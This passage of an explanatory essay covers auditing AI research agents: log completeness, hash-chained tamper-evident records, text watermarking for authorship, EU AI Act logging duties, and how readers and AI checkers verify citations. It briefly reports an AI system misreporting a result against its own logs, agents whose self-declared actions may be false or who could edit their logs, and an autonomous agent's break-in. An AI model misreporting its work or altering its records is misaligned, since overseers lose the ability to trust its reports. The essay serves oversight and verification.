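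Suppose an auditor removes the researcher's note from the orchestrator's context, and the 30% figure disappears from the report. If the figure also disappears in three of ten reruns with the note in place, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the note mattered. If the figure appears in nine of ten runs with the note and one of ten without it, the note almost certainly mattered. The number of runs grows quickly. A report with 40 claims and 20 passages has 800 possible connections, so testing each one with ten reruns would take 8,000 runs.

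A fair rerun also needs the stored page text, the same instructions and the same version of the model. That version may no longer be available. Zhou and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label their training data, but access to it was ending by the time they extended their evaluation to more agents, so they switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They could check that the two models largely agreed, but an auditor who starts after the provider has withdrawn a model can't make that comparison.

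### Steps without an entry

A developer's software can record only what passes through it. When a model provider runs the search on its own servers, the developer may receive the query and a list of results without learning which pages the provider filtered out or how old its stored copies were. Anthropic's search tool encrypts page content, so even a developer who saves everything the tool returns can't read the page text the model received.

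Long runs create another gap because an agent's history may outgrow its context, and software then cuts off or summarizes the older part. An auditor needs both the full text and the shortened version, as with the pages that MS-Agent truncates.

If a research note contains a figure that appears in none of its recorded inputs, the log may be missing a source that the model read, or the model may have invented the figure or remembered it from training. The trace can't show which of these happened, so Hirsch and colleagues' method relies on the log being complete when it labels a sentence containing such a figure a hallucination.

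Wang and colleagues point out that completeness is hard to measure because the missing part of a trace is by definition unrecorded, so nobody can tell from the trace how much is missing. They suggest running the system inside test software that records every step, then scoring the system's own trace against that fuller record. In the work they surveyed, they found no agreed definition of completeness and no established way to produce the fuller record. An auditor can at least check a trace for internal contradictions, such as an agent using a fact after the system had marked it as out of date.

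Incomplete logs have already hampered the investigation of a break-in, which took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An autonomous agent carried out about 17,600 actions over five days (Zorz, 2026). Reading them all at one action per minute would take twelve days without a break. *Halo-record*, Zorz's article for the news site Help Net Security, cites the software developer Brian Kuan, according to whom Hugging Face reported that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs and that reconstructing its actions by hand was impractical.

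### Who wrote the record

The software around an agent adds an entry to the trace whenever the agent calls a tool, whether or not the agent mentions the call. Other entries are the agent's own statements about what it did, a weaker kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues call "declared".

Suppose the researcher's note in the drug run had ended with the sentence "I checked the full trial report." The trace would contain that sentence, but that alone wouldn't show that the check took place. A careful auditor would look for an entry recording that the software had opened the report. If there isn't one, either the statement is false or the log is incomplete.

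In one documented case, The AI Scientist's claim of improved efficiency contradicted its own records. The system misreported a result rather than inventing an action, but the remedy for both is to check the system's account against the logs.

Entries created by software can mislead too. They show that an agent called a tool and what the tool returned, but the tool may have returned something false. The distinction between the two kinds of record also no longer holds if the agent can edit the log, which is possible when it has access to files on the same computer. A recorder is safest in a location the agent can't write to.

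### How hash chaining works

The company that runs an agent can usually edit its log as well. Hash chaining makes such edits easier to detect. A hash works like the checksums described earlier, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash. Here are three entries from the drug run, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

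| Entry | Content | Hash computed from | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page: "Among patients over 65, the drug cut hospital admissions by 30%." | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Summary: "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30%." | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b250 |
| 3 | Note: "A trial found 30% fewer hospital admissions with the drug." | Entry 3 and b250 | 94af |

Suppose the company deletes "Among patients over 65" from entry 1 to hide the searcher's mistake. The entry's hash changes, say to e803, but the log still lists 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the hash will notice the edit.

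The company can avoid this by recalculating the whole chain. The three hashes become e803, 1d77 and 60b2, and the log is consistent again. Now only someone who noted the original final hash, 94af, can tell that the log has changed.

Kuan's open-source package, halo-record, keeps a log of this kind. As the example shows, an operator who alone holds the chain can reseal it just as well after editing records as after deleting them. So Zorz is right that such a chain can't prove that no records are missing, but too generous in writing that it proves nobody altered or reordered them.

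The solution Zorz describes covers both. An outside party, called a witness, periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the company deletes entry 3, the other two still form a valid chain, but the witness's record shows three entries ending in 94af. This protects only entries written before the witness's last visit. If the witness collects the hash once a day, the company has up to a day to rewrite new entries unnoticed.

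Neither the chain nor the witness checks whether entries are true. Entry 2 was misleading when the searcher wrote it, and the chain preserves it exactly. The hashes also wouldn't reveal that the searcher had opened a second page if the software never logged it.

Published descriptions of agent systems rarely show that their traces are protected against undetected changes. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that a system merely logs from tamper-evident ones, in which later changes can be detected, and attested ones, which carry a guarantee that outsiders can verify. In a comparison table with 27 entries, they found no system whose description established either of the stronger levels. Some systems may have protection that their papers don't mention, and the survey wasn't exhaustive. An ordinary log is enough for a developer looking for a fault, who has no reason to falsify it, but it is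 much weaker evidence in a dispute between a company and its customer.

Halo-record, at about 5,300 lines of code, shows that the basic technique is feasible. Kuan says its users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He expects vendors to adopt it because it helps them close deals, but he would benefit if they did, since he plans to fund the project by selling a witness service.

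### Recovering authorship from the final text

Sometimes no log is available, for example because someone has copied a report into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose building a record of authorship into the wording. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it chooses. The shift is too small for a reader to notice, but over many words it forms a statistical pattern. An auditor who has all the keys calculates how well each stretch of text fits each agent:

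Score of an agent at a position = average match between the agent's key and the next *w* tokens

The auditor assigns the stretch of text to the agent with the highest score and looks for points where the top-scoring agent changes. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. General-purpose language models using the text alone got less than a third right.

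The recovered names also helped identify the agent responsible for a failure. With complete transcripts, three existing methods identified that agent in 35% to 54% of cases. After the researchers removed the agents' names, the rate fell to 0–4%. With the hidden patterns, it rose to 22–24%, about half the methods' rate on full transcripts containing the patterns.

The method works only if every agent has used its key from the start, and heavy rewriting gradually erases the pattern. Rewriting is a serious problem for deep research because in a system like AI-Q the orchestrator writes the whole report, whereas the tests used transcripts that kept each agent's own words. The method would presumably assign every sentence to the orchestrator and reveal nothing about the searcher that dropped the age limit. Nian and colleagues also didn't test whether someone could forge another agent's pattern.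 Even perfect results would show only which agent wrote a sentence, and nothing about the pages behind it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU product laws. A general research assistant would probably fall outside both.

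The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

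Two further articles set how long companies must keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, which supply the systems, to keep logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

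None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Garrigues, companies originally had to comply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the logging and retention duties along with most other rules for high-risk systems:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk use listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
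| High-risk product covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

These duties concern events, and neither Article 12 nor the retention rules require anyone to check that an answer matches its sources. A company could record every search, keep the logs for six months and still produce reports whose citations don't support their claims, without breaching any of these articles. The closest requirement is to record who verified a biometric match, which has nothing to do with citations. Six months may also be too short, because a reader may discover an error in a report long after the company has lawfully deleted the log.

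### The cost of keeping the text

Storage is probably the smaller burden. If five subagents each read 50,000 tokens for a report, at about four characters per token, the text comes to a million characters, or roughly one megabyte. A million such reports would take about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Agents typically resend their whole context to the model at every step, so a trace that saves each input in full stores the same text many times. If a context grows evenly to 50,000 tokens over 20 steps, the inputs total 525,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the final context. Developers can avoid most of this duplication by storing each text once and referring to it by its hash.

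Privacy is harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues say that traces may contain personal data, confidential documents, passwords and long-term memories. A question about a particular drug can reveal that the user is ill, and it may stay in the trace long after the user closes the conversation. A complete archive of traces is also an attractive target for attackers.

Developers can keep less, but each reduction takes away something an auditor might need:

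| What the trace keeps | What an auditor can still establish |
|---|---|
| Full text of inputs and outputs | What the page said and where the wording changed |
| Hashes and redacted summaries | Whether a copy from elsewhere matches what the system had |
| Names and times of steps | What ran, and in what order |

Halo-record takes the middle course by storing hashes of the values that pass through the agent, along with summaries stripped of text that matches common formats for secrets and personal data. This filter should remove a credit card number, but it could miss a sentence describing someone's illness, which has no fixed format. For the drug run, nobody could recover the age limit from a hash of the page text, so the hash would help only an auditor who also had an archived copy of the page.

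Wang and colleagues note that protecting privacy conflicts with detecting tampering, because the material a company removes may be what an auditor needs to check. They suggest protecting only the structure of a trace, meaning its steps, connections and order. That could reveal a deleted or reordered step without exposing any content. But protection that doesn't cover the text would miss the edit in the example above, where the company removed four words from entry 1 and left every step in place.

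A chain can protect the text without containing it if the developer puts only the hash of each text in the chain and stores the text separately, with stricter access and its own deletion date. If a user asks for personal data to be erased, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. An auditor can still see that a text existed at that point in the run, but can no longer check any claim against it.

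Passages from public web pages are usually much less sensitive than the user's questions and private files, although the choice of pages can hint at what the user asked. Auditors also need these passages most for checking citations, so a developer who can't justify keeping everything could keep them in full after deleting the private material.

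## How people and automated checkers verify an answer

A link or a stored passage catches an error only if someone compares it with the answer, and readers rarely do.

### What readers do with links

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, and participants clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits to those results pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

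The 1% may be slightly low, because the study counted only the first three cited sources and collected the search pages in April, when an Overview may have cited different sources than when people searched. Many of the searches presumably needed no checking either. In more recent figures, for January to April 2026, Search Engine Land reports that click-through rates fell by nearly 60% when an Overview appeared. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users in which Overviews also substantially reduced clicks, so they seem to be at least partly responsible for the drop.

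People say they are more careful than this. In a 2026 survey reported by Press Gazette, 42% of those who use AI chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder gives the figure as 4% of all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a British study that Ipsos ran for a publishers' association, in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The association has an interest in the subject because publishers lose money when readers don't click. The study also found that almost 40% of daily users of Google's AI Mode ended their search there, compared with about a quarter of monthly users.

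Links can raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Of those shown citations, some got pages found by a Google search for the finished answer, and others got random links from other people's questions. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

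After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The 0.13-point increase could easily be due to chance, since the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. According to the paper's summary, though, trust rose even when the citations were random.

In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Checking only meant holding the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address. People who checked more gave lower trust ratings. This could mean that doubtful people check more, as the team expected, or that checking makes people doubtful. The first explanation seems more likely, because people who had looked at a random citation didn't trust the following answers any less.

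*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In the study, 4,927 US adults saw text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the text with reference links, which were either valid or broken, wrong or invented. Links increased trust, and bad links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. Links also led people to click more and spend more time on the results, so they encouraged some checking. But among everyone who saw AI text, those who trusted it more spent less time on it.

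Reviewers miss bad references too. Fortune (2026) reports that invented citations in at least 53 papers got past reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that assigns at least three reviewers to each paper.

### A consulting report with unreliable citations

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the report's 45 citations and reports errors in them. GPTZero sells software that finds such errors, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But the Financial Times confirmed several of the errors with the organizations concerned in a June 2026 story, which Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*.

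According to the KPMG report, the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The footnote led to a press release about an AI tool for lung cancer, which doesn't mention agents doing any of this. The bank UBS called the report's statements about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG removed the report from some of its websites while it investigated, and said it expects staff to validate content and verify sources.

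GPTZero marked five of the 45 references as accurate. Most of the others had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to identify. It also labeled 12 sources as supporting the text, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it.

The two sets of judgments often differ. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its case study, while 11 of the flawed ones did. A tool that only confirms that a reference exists would have passed the UBS citation, because the article is real even though it doesn't describe AI agents.

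GPTZero thinks an AI research tool produced much of this material. KPMG neither confirmed nor denied this in its statement. ChatGPT and Gemini later cited the report in their answers.

### A checking procedure

Opening the footnotes and comparing them with the text would have revealed most of KPMG's errors. A reader can do this in five steps:

1. **Pick the claims that carry the decision.** These are the ones that would change what you do if they were false. Include claims without a citation.
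2. **Open the original.** If the link leads to a copy or a summary, look for the document it is based on. If the page has changed, look for a stored snapshot.
3. **Find the exact passage.** Search for the number or name, then read the text around it. If the passage isn't there, the source doesn't support the claim, but the claim may still be true.
4. **Compare number, population, date and strength.** All four have to match.
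5. **Look for contrary evidence in the same sources.** Read the tables and limitations, and whatever the answer's other sources say on the point, since a conclusion can be stronger than the evidence as a whole.

The KPMG report has examples of each kind of mismatch in step 4:

| Compare | KPMG report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number | User figures for the health company Doctolib that seem to date from 2022 | 90 million users and 500,000 health professionals |
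| Population | Households whose appliances AI agents manage | Commercial and industrial customers of a startup |
| Date | A Japanese railway's current AI agents | A 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI |
| Strength | AI agents handle triage and referrals in Greater Manchester | An AI tool helps speed up lung cancer diagnosis |

Finding the right word on the page isn't enough. KPMG's source on the Dutch telecom company KPN does mention "agents", but they are human.

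### How many citations to check

Suppose a report has 40 citations and each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. On average four will fail, and the chance that none will is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Even with a failure rate of 1%, about a third of such reports would contain at least one bad citation. In practice, failures tend to cluster, as they did in Google's Overviews. Clustering makes a report with no failures more likely, but at a 10% failure rate the average is still four.

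A reader who can't check everything may want to estimate the failure rate from a random sample. If all *n* citations in the sample hold, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Citations checked, all good | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

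Thirty good citations in a row can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly this upper limit, which is 10% for a sample of 30.

The formula assumes that the sample comes from a much larger pool, such as all the reports a department receives in a year. If the 30 citations come from a single report with 40, only ten remain unchecked. If that report had three bad citations, a random 30 would miss all of them only 1.2% of the time, so a reader who finds none in the sample can be 95% confident that the report has at most two.

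Random sampling suits someone comparing two products or deciding whether to accept a large batch of reports. It is the wrong choice when a few claims matter far more than the rest. If a doctor will act on one dose in a document with 400 citations, a random sample of 30 has a 7.5% chance of including it, so the doctor should check the dose directly. A sample can also look reassuring if it is mostly easy facts and the errors are in recent figures. Sampling citations also misses any claims that have no citation.

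The formula doesn't work for a sample chosen in some other way. The first 30 citations in a report may be more reliable than the last 30, and a reader who picks citations that look suspicious will probably overestimate the failure rate.

### The time it takes

Checking an answer can use up the time the AI saved. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that verifying one claim in a deep research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

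Few readers need every claim in an answer. Checking a claim is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm from acting on the error, outweighs the effort of checking. If a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and takes five minutes to check, checking saves time on average when the error would waste more than 50 minutes. A drug dose is easily worth checking by this standard, though a restaurant's opening hours may not be.

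The objection is much stronger for work where nearly every claim matters, such as a literature review for publication. Checking one properly could take as long as writing it. The AI system may still save time by finding the sources, but a person has to read them.

### Experts and AI agents as checkers

Another option is to leave the checking to AI. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues tested how well this works on reports about research questions in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. They asked whether the scientific literature as a whole supports a claim, because a cited page may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

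In one study, PhD-level specialists checked reports in their own fields that included hidden test claims with known answers. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. Experts working alone judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Because most of these claims were wrong, the score mainly reflects how often experts missed a planted error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the 60.8% is a poor guide to how experts would do on an ordinary report.

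The experts then reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents, and changed their own verdict only if the agent's case was better. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, their accuracy reached 90.9%. Converted from percentages to claims, the results of the first round were:

| Expert alone | Agent | Claims | Expert correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
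| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts rejected most of the agent's mistakes and accepted most of its corrections. When an expert and the agent had both been wrong, a second look never helped. In this round at least, the gain therefore seems to come from the agent's evidence and not simply from more time.

Huang and colleagues also built a checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, which searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about details that a summary would omit. It matched the benchmark's verdicts on 83.4% of 621 claims when running on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% when running on GPT-5. Four older fact-checking programs, which mostly work from search snippets, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. They often rejected sound claims because the evidence was spread across a document.

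DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because earlier rounds had used its proposals to revise the benchmark's verdicts, although experts had to approve each change. On SciFact, a separate set of scientific claims, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time. The estimate rose to 94.7% after the team reviewed the disagreements, but such a review can't find cases where the agent and the label were both wrong. Newer models may well exceed all of these figures.

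With GPT-4.1, checking one claim cost $1.16, or about $46 for a report with 40 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $8.40 per report, but it also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

An imperfect checker can still save a person a lot of work. Suppose that four of a report's 40 citations are bad, and that the checker catches 80% of bad citations but also flags 10% of good ones. It will flag about seven on average, so a person can review those instead of all 40. But if each citation has a 10% chance of being bad and the checker misses 20% of bad ones, each has a 2% chance of being bad and unflagged. The chance that a report with 40 citations has no unflagged bad ones is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A person should therefore check the claims a decision depends on, even if the checker didn't flag their citations.

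### What the checker needs to see

The 80% in that example assumes that the checker has the evidence it needs. In the invented drug run, the age limit never reached the research notes, so a checker that has only those notes will approve the final sentence. Neither a more capable model nor a human colleague can catch the omission using the same notes.

If half of all failures start in the notes, a checker without the original pages will miss all of those and perhaps a fifth of the rest. Each citation then has a 6% chance of being bad and unflagged, compared with 2% when the checker has the pages. The chance that a report with 40 citations has no unflagged bad ones falls from 45% to about 8%.

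Huang and colleagues found signs of the same limit when they had AI agents review each other's verdicts. A weak agent reviewing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent reviewing a weak one. The researchers concluded that auditing is "constrained by available evidence" more than by skill at judging disputes.

A checker should therefore get the claim and the link, without the writer's notes, and fetch the page itself. To judge whether the claim is true, it also has to search beyond that page. In the PayPal case, for example, the outdated article may have fully supported the answer, so a checker would have needed a newer page to find the error.
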